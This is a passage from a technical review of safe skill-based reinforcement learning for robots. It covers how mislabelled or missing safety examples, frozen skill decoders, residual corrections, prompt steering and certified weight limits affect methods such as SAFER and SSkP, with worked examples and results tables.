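This worked better in most of their tests, which included π0 and a physical arm. But it offers little safety by itself. They mostly set $\delta=0.35$, which by their approximation limits the divergence from the original noise to 0.175. Pinsker's inequality, which turns a divergence into a limit on the change in any probability, would still allow the share of unsafe actions to rise by 30 percentage points. Guaranteeing a rise of less than one point would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0004, which would leave the policy almost no room to learn.

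The recent work most similar to SAFER is an experiment in *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark whose simulator measures damage to objects. A generative model learned from 25 safe and 25 unsafe human demonstrations how to put an item on a shelf. A high-level policy then used the damage signal to learn which latent vectors to choose, and became safer. Because the decoder imitates both safe and unsafe demonstrations, only the high-level policy guards against damage. The method therefore needs a measure of damage on every new task, and it was also tested in simulation.

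Other researchers have used safety labels on physical robots without a skill space. *SafeLoop* (2026) adds a risk predictor to a vision-language-action model and moves the robot back to an earlier safe position when danger builds up. The predictor was trained partly on labelled photographs of the real scene. In tests on a pair of real arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% without lowering the success rate. It is closer to SSkP than to SAFER, because the labels train a separate predictor and the model that generates the actions is unchanged.

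Training the model itself on the safety labels has worked less well on real robots. When *MANIGUARD* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models on safety-annotated demonstrations, the share of attempts that were both safe and successful rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. Adding more of the same demonstrations didn't help on tasks the models had not mastered, and the unsafe behaviours seen in simulation reappeared on the physical robot. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also changes the whole model, but with constrained reinforcement learning.

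*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a single cautious policy instead of a set of skills. A policy trained in a simulator kept learning on a real machine and roughly doubled its reward without breaking the safety constraint at any point in training. This is better evidence for safe learning on hardware than any skill-space method has, but the policy was specific to one task, so it doesn't show that safety carries over from old tasks to new ones.

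## Wrong labels and missing examples of harm

In most of the skill-space experiments, the labels came from a simulator, which registers every contact and fall. On a physical robot, the labels would come from people or sensors, which make mistakes. An annotator can overlook a violation, mark a harmless step as a violation, or mark the crash instead of the acceleration that caused it. The data may also lack examples of some kinds of harm because they never happened during recording.

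Slack and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels could keep SAFER from learning useful skills, but did not test this. The direct experiments on label errors used methods that learn a single task, without reusable skills.

### Violations marked as safe

The formula for the density that SAFER's objective favours gives a rough idea of what overlooked violations do. Fix a state, let $s(a)$ and $u(a)$ be the distributions of the truly safe and truly unsafe actions there, and suppose that a share $\delta$ of the data marked safe is in fact unsafe. If the overlooked violations resemble the marked ones, the weight of an action becomes

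$$q_{\text{safe}}(a)-\lambda\,q_{\text{unsafe}}(a)=(1-\delta)\,s(a)+(\delta-\lambda)\,u(a).$$

For an action that is always unsafe, $s(a)$ is zero, so training raises the action's likelihood instead of lowering it when $\delta$ is larger than $\lambda$. At $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the larger of the two values that Slack and colleagues tried, this happens when more than one in 10,000 steps marked safe is an overlooked violation.

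The table shows the total probability of unsafe actions in the learned density. This is $(\delta-\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, or zero if $\delta$ is below $\lambda$.

| Unsafe share of the "safe" data | $\lambda=10^{-4}$ | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 4.99% | 4.04% | 0% |

At SAFER's setting, the unsafe probability stays close to $\delta$. The decoder is no more dangerous than one that only imitates the mislabelled data, but the unsafe examples have barely helped. A larger $\lambda$ tolerates more errors but also suppresses actions that are only sometimes unsafe, like the slanted lift in the earlier example.

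Annotators would have to be very accurate to stay below the turning point. Suppose a million recorded steps include 50,000 violations, and the annotators overlook one in a hundred. The data marked safe then contain 500 violations among 950,500 steps, which is about five times $\lambda$. To stay below the turning point, they would have to overlook no more than about one violation in 500.

This calculation assumes that the network can represent any density and that each action in a given state is either always safe or always unsafe. The turning point should partly carry over to a real network, because marked and overlooked violations act through the same logarithm and their average pushes are in the ratio $\lambda$ to $\delta$. Gradient clipping and the freeze on the unsafe term would shift the turning point. The formula also leaves out a disadvantage of real networks. SAFER's unsafe examples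 probably help most in regions with no safe examples to oppose them, and overlooked violations put supposedly safe examples in those regions.

LSPC has no such turning point. In the earlier red-light example with $\lambda=2$, braking had a probability of 74.5%, keeping speed 25.2% and speeding up 0.3%. If annotators overlook a random third of the costs, the cost estimates fall from 1 to 0.67 for keeping speed and from 3 to 2 for speeding up. The probabilities become 59.3%, 39.1% and 1.6%. Braking is still the most likely action and speeding up the least likely, but the car runs the light more often.

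### A latent bound computed from wrong labels

SAFER's latent bound comes from the same labels as the decoder. If annotators overlook a share $m$ of the violations, the true unsafe share within the bound is the measured share divided by $1-m$. If they overlook a third, a measured share of 15% means a true share of 22.5%. A high-level policy that chooses some vectors $k$ times as often as random sampling would could then violate the constraint in up to $22.5k$ percent of steps. This upper limit reaches 100% when $k$ is about 4.4, compared with about 6.7 if the labels are correct.

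The correction assumes that annotators overlook violations equally often everywhere in the latent space. They may instead overlook a particular kind, such as contacts hidden behind the gripper. The decoder then learns these contacts as normal behaviour and is likely to place many of them near the centre of the space. A region with 1,000 recorded actions could contain 150 marked violations and another 150 overlooked ones, so its actual violation rate would be 30%, not the 15% given by the labels.

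A small set of carefully checked labels can reveal the error, whereas recomputing the share from the original labels can't. If an expert inspects 200 randomly chosen recorded actions within the bound and finds 30 violations, the true share of violations among all such actions is probably between 11% and 21%.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) build a method around such a sample. A network trained on 1,000 comparisons of short clips learns which states are safer and scores whole recordings. A policy then imitates the recordings that score above a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, they take 200 random recordings, each labelled by whether its total cost exceeded the limit. They then apply a statistical test that has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the recordings are unsafe. If no cut-off passes, the method issues no certificate,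 which happened on 11 of 15 simulated tasks.

Flipping 30% of the comparisons reduced the share of truly safe recordings in the selection by 5 to 14 percentage points on navigation tasks and by 38 points for a swimming robot. In a more realistic test, where the simulated annotator erred mostly on close comparisons, the share hardly changed on the navigation tasks but still fell by up to 33 points for the swimming robot. The rate of false certificates stayed within 10% throughout because the 200 labels were correct. If those labels had missed a third of the unsafe recordings, a certified unsafe share of 25% could really have been 37.5%.

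The certificate covers only the training data, not the policy trained on it. For the swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 per episode, above the limit of 20.

### Safe steps marked as violations

Random false alarms do little harm to SAFER's decoder, at least according to the formula. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the steps marked unsafe is really safe, the formula multiplies the weight of every safe action by the same factor, $1-\lambda\varepsilon$, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

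Consistent false alarms are much worse. Suppose a contact sensor triggers whenever the arm comes within a centimetre of the container wall. In a narrow container, every lift brings the arm that close, so every lift is labelled unsafe and none remains in the safe data. Training then drives the density of lifting towards zero, and the high-level policy can't recover the skill because the decoder is frozen.

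False alarms also make the latent bound too tight. If a third of the marked violations within the bound are harmless, a measured violation rate of 15% is really 10%. An engineer who shrinks the region until the measured rate falls to 15% may remove movements that the arm needs for exploration.

Engineers can create false alarms by treating everything outside a set of known safe examples as unsafe. *DexDICE* (2026) warns that cost critics trained this way overestimate the size of the unsafe region. The resulting policy may be too cautious, or the critic may become so unreliable that it lets unsafe actions through.

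Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) tested false alarms directly in *OSIL*. Their method receives 50 recordings marked as bad and a larger unlabelled collection. It learns a cost model that assigns the bad recordings a higher cost than the others, then trains a policy to imitate the collection while keeping the predicted cost low. They replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the bad recordings with random ones from the collection, on a task in which a simulated robot circles close to a boundary. Performance fell as more were replaced, but at 20% the method still did better than the alternatives they tested.

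These false alarms were mild. The random recordings had an average cost of about 130, compared with 248 for the bad ones, so many of them were unsafe too. Replacing half of the "bad" set with random recordings would still have left its average cost at about 189.

### Blame on the wrong step

A label can be correct about the moment of harm and still teach a model the wrong behaviour. In the earlier example, a driver speeds up towards a queue of stopped cars and crashes. If the driver was braking hard at impact, a SAFER-style label marks the braking as unsafe. The model is then trained to imitate the acceleration and to assign lower density to hard braking behind a stopped car. A smooth decoder may also make braking less likely a few metres further back, where it would have prevented the crash.

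The mistake carries over to the latent bound, because the procedure counts the acceleration as safe and the braking as unsafe. A high-level policy rewarded for speed can then find the acceleration well within the bound.

LSPC's cost critic carries the cost back to earlier steps, and SSkP marks the 10 steps before a violation. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, instead learn how to spread the blame. Their data contain one label per recording, which gives the step at which a safety monitor stopped the agent, if it did. A sequence model learns to predict from the opening part of a recording whether it will end in a stop. Each step then receives a cost equal to the change in the prediction. With $p_t$ for the prediction after step $t$, and $p_0=0$, this is

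$$\text{cost}_t=p_t-p_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the predictions after each of five steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, and the crash happens at the fifth. The costs are 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, plus a correction of 0.10 at the last step so that they add up to 1. Half of the total cost is assigned to the third step, where the driver accelerated.

Gelo and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged under a limit on total cost, however poor the predictions are, because each recording's total stays the same. The proof doesn't cover discounted costs, which count for more if they move to an earlier step, or SAFER's limit on violations in each state. To use these costs in SAFER, an engineer would have to pick a cut-off, such as marking every step above 0.3 as unsafe. Lowering the cut-off would miss fewer causes but produce more false alarms.

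They tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard, with 5,000 recordings for each. It led to fewer violations than leaving the whole cost at the last step or training a classifier to recognise dangerous steps. In one further highway test, they shifted the stop labels by up to 15 steps in either direction, and in another they flipped the labels of 20% of the recordings. Both kinds of error raised violations more for the alternatives than for their method. However, they reused the cost limit they had chosen with clean labels, which an engineer with only noisy labels would not have.

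The costs spread across the steps reflect correlation rather than causation, as Gelo and colleagues acknowledge. If many recorded crashes happened in fog, the prediction rises when fog appears, and the increase is attributed to whatever the driver does at that step. *TraCeS* (2025), which also learns from labels on whole recordings, likewise aims for a useful substitute for the true cost of each step.

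Another remedy is to discard the whole recording if it ends badly. Haroon and Fleming used the benchmark's true costs to compare imitation of safe recordings with imitation of safe segments. Policies trained on whole recordings met the cost limit on 12 of 15 tasks, while those trained on segments met it on only 2. A segment that precedes a violation counts as safe on its own, so this result would be expected if the causes of harm often lie outside the segment where the harm occurs. Weighting individual steps also failed in some cases where the costs were exact; for a running robot, it led to a cost of 235 against a limit of 20. But discarding whole recordings also removes their safe steps and any skill that appears only in attempts that later went wrong.

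### When the recorded violations are not typical

SSkP's positive-unlabelled loss accounts for overlooked violations by using the known ones to represent them. This works only if the known violations are typical of all violations.

Suppose 10% of the pairs of states and skills are risky. Half of these lead to forward falls and half to sideways falls, but all the known violations are forward falls. The part of the loss that should measure errors on safe pairs then becomes

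$$L^0(D_u)-0.1\,L^0(D_p)=0.9\,L^0(\text{safe})+0.05\,L^0(\text{sideways})-0.05\,L^0(\text{forward}).$$

With typical violations, the last two terms would cancel. Here, the loss treats the sideways falls as safe, so it is lowest when the predictor assigns zero risk to a pair that always leads to a sideways fall. SSkP's search can therefore steer the robot towards such a fall. The predictor gets a correct example only after the robot has fallen sideways during practice.

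Recorded violations are likely to be untypical. Zhang and Guo collected their recordings from a well-trained agent, which had already learned to avoid easy mistakes that a new policy will still make. Their labels also cover only the last 10 steps before a violation, so the early part of a fall is unlabelled. Human operators step in when they notice danger, so the accidents that remain are mostly ones they did not see coming. Each recording also stops at the first violation, so it leaves out what would have followed, such as a dropped pot rolling towards somebody's feet.

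Zhang and Guo reduced the amount of data but did not vary the kinds of violation in it. With a tenth of the recordings, SSkP's ratio of reward to violations fell from 23.5 to 10.1 for the four-legged robot and from 8.9 to 4.9 for the hopper. The smaller dataset also had fewer examples for learning the skills themselves, so these results don't isolate the effect of having fewer violations.

### Kinds of harm that nobody recorded

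The correction for overlooked violations fails for a kind of harm that is absent from the recordings. The overlooked share $m$ is then 1, so the measured share is zero whatever the true share is, and the correction would require dividing by $1-m = 0$. SAFER's decoder has no examples that lower the density of the harmful action, and nothing in the recordings trains its safety variable to encode the danger. The latent bound excludes the action only if it happens to lie far from the centre.

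Even if a large dataset contains no examples of a harm, that harm may occur often in use. If a million independent steps contain no example, the harm's true rate could be as high as three in a million at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that takes ten actions a second would cause the harm about once every nine hours. Real steps are not independent, so the rate could be higher, and a new policy may encounter situations the data don't cover. Slack and colleagues expect the latent bound to hold in new situations only if the data cover most of what the agent will encounter. They also warn that SAFER may struggle to learn general safety constraints if nobody has recorded or can simulate unsafe behaviour.

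Burnwal and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. In one experiment, they filled part of the bad set with low-reward recordings, which left fewer examples of high-cost behaviour. None of the methods they compared learned a safe policy on either of two tasks. The shortage of dangerous examples may not be the only cause of this failure, because the change also made "bad" mean either low reward or high cost.

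### Collecting violations on purpose

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studies which recordings an agent needs before it can practise safely. The method requires some demonstrations that reach the goal and others that deliberately break the constraint. A classifier learns where the dangerous areas are from the violations. Another network uses the successes to learn a safe set, meaning the states from which it predicts the agent can finish the task. A planner then picks actions that avoid the dangerous areas and lead back to the safe set.

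They varied the number of demonstrations on three simulated navigation tasks with camera images. In the first, the agent steers around a block by setting its velocity, and it earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In the second, it moves through a narrow pipe between two chambers, and it needed at least 50. The third is like the first except that the agent controls its acceleration, and no number of demonstrations was enough for reliable learning.

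In each failure, the agent had too few demonstrations and often missed the goal. Each miss shrank the safe set, until the agent expected every move to be unsafe and stayed where it started. Quessy and colleagues therefore delete the latest 25 attempts from the training data if their return is too low. With this change, called optimistic forgetting, the agent needed only 25 demonstrations for the block task and learned to reach the goal in the acceleration task from 125. However, the deleted attempts may include recent collisions, so the method can also discard new evidence about danger.

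In a second experiment on the block task, Quessy and colleagues used 100 successful and 100 violating demonstrations from different sources. Hand-written controllers gave the fastest start. An agent that had taught itself varied behaviours over 4 million steps supplied more diverse demonstrations, including collisions from random starting points. Learning from these took longer but produced a larger safe set after 50 attempts. They conclude that diversity makes exploration safer, but they infer this from maps of the safe set. Their learning curves show return, not violations. The self-taught agent also needed a penalty for hitting the block, so someone had to identify the danger in advance.

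The 200 demonstrations were always half successes and half violations, so the experiment doesn't show how many violations are enough. It also had only one hazard, a block in a fixed place. A kitchen robot would need examples of burns, cuts, spills and breakages, and researchers can collect most of these on purpose only in a simulator that models them.

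## Missing behaviours and skills that cannot change

Offline data may also lack examples of useful behaviour, which limits what the agent can achieve however long it trains. A task may need a movement that nobody recorded. Or the decoder may produce a skill that is almost right, but the agent can't adjust it because the decoder is frozen.

Suppose the safe skills in some state produce actions between −0.5 and 0.5, and the reward for an action $a$ is $1-|a-0.8|$. The high-level policy does best by choosing 0.5, for a reward of 0.7. Adding a correction of 0.3 would raise the reward to 1. But the labelled recordings contain no action above 0.5 in this state, so they give no evidence on whether 0.8 is safe. If the action is the force of a gripper, 0.8 may hold a glass firmly or break it. The reward curve doesn't reveal that the skills are limiting the reward, because it levels off at 0.7 just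 as it would if the learning algorithm had got stuck.

In SAFER, the latent bound can create the same ceiling even if the right action is in the recordings. With the flow $f(z)=0.25z$ and a bound of 2, actions again lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and reaching 0.8 requires $z=3.2$. SAFER's agents rarely succeeded with very tight bounds. This ceiling might also explain their low success on Tasks 1 and 4, though Slack and colleagues didn't test this. Engineers could widen the bound to 3.2, but this would also allow actions from −0.8 to −0.5, which the task doesn't need and may be unsafe.

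### Less data and poorer data

Zhang and Guo trained SSkP on four fractions of its 100,000 recorded steps. The table shows their measure of reward per violation, with the spread across five runs.

| Share of the offline data | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 8.86 ± 1.93 |
| 50% | 19.30 ± 9.33 | 7.96 ± 1.23 |
| 20% | 15.09 ± 10.56 | 6.17 ± 1.15 |
| 10% | 10.06 ± 6.79 | 4.94 ± 0.88 |

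If the spreads are standard deviations, cutting the data to a tenth lowers the score by about four standard errors on Hopper but by less than two on Ant, where the runs vary widely. Halving the data makes no clear difference on either robot. With a tenth of the data, SSkP scores slightly below SMBPO on Hopper (4.94 against 5.74), although SMBPO uses no offline data. The experiment varied only the amount of data, so if the smaller datasets were random samples, every behaviour became rarer but probably none disappeared.

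Wilcoxson and colleagues tested SUPE, their method for learning skills from recordings without reward or safety labels, on deliberately incomplete data. For a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, they deleted every recorded step within a set distance of the goal. The robot learned somewhat more slowly but ended up as successful as with the full data. The same happened when they kept only 5% of the recordings. Every skill-based method failed completely when the recordings came from a robot that moved in random directions with a lot of noise.

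This is probably because a robot walks in much the same way everywhere, so walking skills learned elsewhere still work near the goal. Reusing skills can't make up for a movement that is missing from all the recordings. It also affects safety, because skills can carry an agent into places that have no safety labels. If there were a hole in the floor near the goal, it would be absent from the data, and the robot would still walk there.

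### What unlabelled recordings can add

Recordings without safety labels are easier to collect, so they are an obvious source of missing behaviours. SUPE uses them first to learn four-step skills and then, with estimated rewards, to train the high-level policy on the new task.

Learning skills from the old recordings and reusing the recordings themselves both help. Across 12 goals in three mazes, SUPE took 25,000 steps on average to first reach the goal. An agent that had the skills but discarded the recordings needed 80,000 steps, and one that reused the recordings but had no skills needed 46,000. Learning without any old data took 190,000, counting each run that never found the goal as 300,000.

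Without a label or a rule, a recording shows what somebody did and what happened next, but not whether the outcome was acceptable. Suppose engineers have 10,000 steps labelled safe and add 90,000 unlabelled ones, of which 5% are violations. If they treat all 100,000 as safe, 4.5% of the "safe" data is unsafe. The decoder would then reproduce violations at nearly this rate, according to the earlier formula for SAFER's density.

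The engineers could instead train a classifier on the labelled steps and use it to label the rest. But it would probably be least accurate on behaviours missing from the labelled data, and those behaviours are the reason for adding the unlabelled recordings. It is safer to use unlabelled data to learn what the robot's surroundings look like or how they respond to actions, since neither use makes the decoder more likely to produce a recorded action.

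Wilcoxson and colleagues also dropped SPiRL's penalty for departing from the skill prior because their agent learned better without it. If the prior had been learned from safe recordings, that penalty would have been one of the safeguards.

### Skills that run to the end

SSkP's decoder receives only the latent vector, and the agent carries out all 10 actions unless a violation stops it. A delivery robot that takes 20 actions a second and drives at 2 metres per second would travel a metre before choosing another skill. If a child steps out after the second action, the other eight are already fixed, and the risk predictor scored the skill before the child appeared. A decoder that receives the state at every step can react within a skill, but only in ways it has learned from the data, and the high-level policy still can't change the skill.

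Shorter skills would allow more frequent choices but make distant goals harder to find, and no fixed length suits every situation. In SUPE's tests on seven tasks, four-step skills worked better on average than two-step or eight-step skills, but eight-step skills were better for moving a football and for kitchen tasks.

*NBDI* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the length of a skill vary by ending it when the current state and action are unusual in the recordings. The novelty of a state-action pair is $1/(np)$, where $n$ is the number of times the recordings visit the state and $p$ is the share of those visits that contain the action. Suppose the recordings pass through a corridor 100 times, always straight ahead, and through a crossroads 100 times, leaving 25 times in each of four directions. The novelty is 0.01 in the corridor and 0.04 at the crossroads. Novelty is also high in places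 the recordings rarely visit, so NBDI tends to choose a new skill both there and where several options exist.

Exact counts don't work for camera images, so a network learns to predict what follows each action. Its prediction error is used as the measure of novelty, and the state-action pairs with roughly the highest 3% of errors become stopping points. The decoder learns to output a stop signal with each action, and a skill lasts at most 30 steps. On new tasks, 17% to 31% of skills ended early.

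NBDI learned faster or reached higher rewards than SPiRL in two mazes, a kitchen and a block-stacking task, all simulated. When Kim and colleagues replaced the expert recordings for a maze with noisy ones from a mediocre policy, NBDI reached the goal in 28% or 22% of attempts, depending on the amount of noise, while SPiRL never did. They also added NBDI to SiMPL, which trains on several tasks before learning a new one. After 20 attempts at an unfamiliar goal, the success rate was 56.0% with NBDI and 14.3% with skills of fixed length. After 500 attempts, both were at 99%. The stopping threshold needs tuning, and a poor choice removed NBDI's advantage over SPiRL.

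Kim and colleagues did not measure safety costs, and novelty is a poor substitute for risk because a busy road that appears in thousands of recordings has low novelty however dangerous it is. Ending a skill early can also be dangerous, for example if a robot arm stops pouring hot water halfway and reaches for a plate. The recordings may include many examples of each skill completed safely, but none of a switch from one to the other partway through.

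Whether a safety argument still holds when skills vary in length depends on whether it covers single actions or whole skills. SAFER's argument concerns single actions, so it doesn't depend on when a skill ends. SSkP's predictor estimates the risk of a whole skill of 10 actions, so it would need retraining for skills of varying length, but the agent could then run its search again at each stopping point. A skill could also end when the predicted risk rises, rather than when novelty rises.

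*SkillHarness* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents that operate a computer through its screen. It stores each skill with the conditions under which the skill works. If a condition no longer holds, for instance because a pop-up window has appeared, the agent can abandon the skill and let a language model plan the next steps. This avoids repeating an invalid skill, but the new plan may be unsafe even if the stored skills are safe.

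### Adding a learned correction

A different remedy keeps the skill but adjusts its actions. Rana, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Skill Policies*, freeze the decoder and train a second policy that reads the state, the chosen latent vector and the decoder's action $a'$. It outputs a correction, and the robot executes

$$a=a'+\delta a.$$

The high-level policy learns from the total reward of each skill, and the correction policy learns from the reward at every step. An untrained correction is mostly noise, so a weight $w$ phases it in. The weight is about 0.05 at the start, 0.5 after 10,000 steps and 0.95 after 20,000.

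The skills came from simple scripted controllers in a simulator. One controller grasped a block and moved it across an empty table, but never lifted it more than 3 centimetres. The new tasks included placing the block on a larger one, which needs a higher lift, putting it into a tray with raised edges, and pushing it across a more slippery table. Rana and colleagues report that their method learned faster and reached higher rewards than SPiRL and PARROT on all four tasks. Without the correction, the final rewards were lower. The skills also helped, as 45.4% of the steps drawn from their skill prior in the first 20,000 steps moved an object, compared with 0.56% for random motor commands.

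The training objective does not include safety. Rana and colleagues describe the correction as restoring full control over the robot, but full control would remove the protection a safe decoder provides. An engineer could limit the correction to, say, 0.1, but in the opening example this would raise the reward only to 0.8.

*ReinforceGen* (2025) subtracts a penalty of $\alpha\,\|\delta a\|^2$ from the objective for a correction. In the example, the agent maximises $0.7+\delta a-\alpha\,\delta a^2$ for corrections up to 0.3. With $\alpha=1$ it applies the full correction of 0.3, and with $\alpha=5$ it applies 0.1. A larger penalty keeps the action closer to the skill, but that doesn't help if the glass breaks at 0.55.

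With SAFER, one could check each corrected action by running the flow backwards and testing whether its $z$ lies within the latent bound. This preserves whatever protection the bound provides, but the correction then adds no new actions, because the high-level policy could have produced any action that passes the test by choosing that $z$ itself. An autoencoder, by contrast, may be unable to reproduce some actions from the safe recordings. A correction could recover these actions without leaving the labelled data, provided that a separate check, such as a risk predictor, rejects the others.

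A correction can go beyond the recordings more safely if the robot can measure the danger directly. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) starts from one demonstrated movement of a robot arm, described by a smooth curve through 15 points in each of six coordinates, three for position and three for orientation. The policy shifts five neighbouring points at a time, and the method couples the shifts to keep the curve smooth. The system updates a map of the distance to the nearest obstacle as things move, and uses it to compute a penalty that grows as the arm gets closer. A second term draws the path towards positions that a planner has found to be safe and reachable.

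They tested this on pushing a moving cube and on removing a metal bar from a conveyor belt without touching a second bar. The table gives the success rate, then the collision rate, for 100 simulated attempts per task and 10 attempts with a real arm. The residual method learns a correction to the average of 20 demonstrations.

| Method | Cube, simulated | Bar, simulated | Bar, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
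| All points at once, no safety terms | 18%; 68% | 44%; 54% | 10%; 70% |
| Residual correction | 5%; 3% | 11%; 8% | 0%; 20% |
| Five points, planner term only | 79%; 12% | 90%; 7% | 60%; 30% |
| Five points, distance terms only | 77%; 9% | 93%; 3% | 70%; 20% |
| Five points, both terms | 89%; 5% | 98%; 1% | 90%; 10% |

The residual method had few collisions in simulation because it mostly kept away from the bars. The full method did the task and still rarely collided, although on the real arm it had nine successes and one collision. Unlike safety labels on old recordings, its distance map works in places the demonstration never visited. But the map covers only collisions, and Haque and colleagues say their method gives no formal guarantee. The method also doesn't account for errors in the measured distances.

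*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reverses the roles by freezing the task policy and training a correction that keeps the system safe while changing the policy's action as little as possible. Training the correction took about four hours. A skill-based robot could apply a task correction first and a safety correction last, so that no later step can undo the safety correction. Its safety would then depend on the last network rather than on the labelled skill space.

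### Steering a frozen model with prompts

Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, change neither the weights nor the actions directly. Their method, SAS, uses a transformer that predicts the next action from the preceding states and actions, together with a world model that predicts the next state. The transformer has no separate skill decoder, but they interpret a prompt, here a short sequence of states and actions placed before the real ones, as selecting a hidden skill. SAS creates the prompt as follows:

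1. From the starting state, the model imagines several sequences of states and actions.
2. SAS finds the least familiar step in each sequence and keeps the sequence whose least familiar step is the most familiar.
3. It uses a few steps of this sequence as a first prompt and lets the model imagine further sequences.
4. Among these, it picks the sequence that most often satisfies a Lyapunov condition, which requires a measure based on familiarity not to rise from one step to the next. A few steps of this sequence become the final prompt.

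Familiarity here means an estimate $\hat\rho(s,a)$ of how often the model would visit a state and take an action there. Suppose the three steps of one imagined drive have estimates of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.30, and those of another have 0.10, 0.08 and 0.10. SAS keeps the second drive because its lowest estimate is higher, even though the first has the higher average.

On 12 Safety Gymnasium tasks, SAS lowered the average cost of a transformer trained with cost information from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the limit, while the reward stayed at 0.39. The number of tasks within the limit rose from three to nine, though the cost rose slightly on three tasks. In separate tests on walking robots, SAS reduced a humanoid's failed episodes from 20% to 10% with expert data. With data from a mediocre policy, the humanoid still failed in 87% of episodes and a one-legged hopper failed in all of them.

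Han and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that the chosen imagined sequence leaves a set of familiar states and actions. The bound shrinks as the number of imagined sequences grows, provided that the data are familiar enough on average. However, familiar states and actions can include harmful ones. If most recorded drivers ran a red light at some junction, running it would count as familiar. The method lowers costs in these tests probably because the recorded experts mostly avoided hazards, which is also Han and colleagues' explanation. They acknowledge that any guarantee depends on how well the data cover the situations the agent will meet.

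If every behaviour a frozen model can produce is safe, the model stays safe under any prompt. A safety argument that relies on harmful actions being rare no longer holds under prompting, because a prompt changes how likely each action is. Prompting also does little about missing behaviours. In the opening example, SAS would favour familiar actions and so steer the agent away from 0.8.

### Changing the weights within certified limits

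Engineers could also unfreeze the decoder and train it on the new task, but ordinary training may overwrite what it learned from the unsafe examples. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this for a policy with a finite list of actions. The method starts with a function that marks each action in each state as safe or unsafe, and a policy whose preferred action is always safe. It then computes a range for every weight in the network such that the policy's preferred action remains safe for any combination of weights within these ranges. After each training update, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit.

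For example, suppose a network has only two weights. The safe action's score is the first weight, 2, and the unsafe action's score is the second, 1. If each weight may change by up to $r$, the safe score is at least $2-r$ and the unsafe score is at most $1+r$, so the safe action always scores higher when $r$ is below 0.5. For a real network, the method computes such ranges layer by layer. The limits on the scores are valid but become looser with depth, so the method certifies a smaller range of weight changes for deeper networks.

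In two grid worlds, one of them a frozen lake with holes in the ice, policies trained this way stayed safe on the old task while learning a new one. Policies trained with a common method that only penalises changes to important weights sometimes lost the safe behaviour.

Of these remedies, this one comes closest to keeping the original safety argument intact while the network changes. But the certificate covers only the old task. If the holes are in different places on the new lake, the agent may walk into them. The certificate also covers only the policy's preferred action, whereas the agent normally tries other actions during reinforcement learning. Anisimov and colleagues could list all the dangerous states because their worlds are small. Applying the method to a skill decoder would mean certifying continuous actions for every latent vector within the bound and every camera image the robot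 might receive.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) combines this approach with a correction. It leaves a certified controller unchanged and adds a neural network beside it. The network's last layer starts at zero, so the initial policy is identical to the certified one. A projection then adjusts the updates to preserve safety. A skill decoder could start the same way, but a decoder learned from labelled recordings has no certificate to preserve.

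### Learning the missing behaviour

If the recordings lack a behaviour, the robot can also try to discover it. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) did this on a real four-legged robot with a method called URSA. During five hours of practice, the robot collected 4,096 points that describe different ways of walking. A person had defined upright postures as safe, and only behaviour from safe states could enter the collection. A critic predicted the future safety cost of each skill, and the robot was trained to keep this cost within the limit.

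When Grillotti and colleagues then disabled joints or whole legs, the robot could look for a walk that still worked. URSA outperformed both comparison methods in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot and in five of nine in simulation. A method that keeps a few nearly optimal skills did better than URSA when the simulated robot lost whole legs. The real-world results come from only two runs.

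URSA can find movements that are not in the recordings, but the robot has to try them, and URSA's critic learns about falls from failed attempts. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) adds a check before each action while a pre-trained policy continues to learn. A world model predicts the safety cost over the next few steps, and a recovery policy takes over if the prediction exceeds a threshold. But the prediction is least reliable for the unfamiliar actions that the robot needs to learn.

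The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that offline training does not avoid this problem. Once a policy starts to collect new data, it has to meet the safety requirements of a system in operation. The gripper's first test at a force of 0.8 therefore needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the old labels, such as a force sensor that stops the grip in time or a plastic cup in place of the glass.
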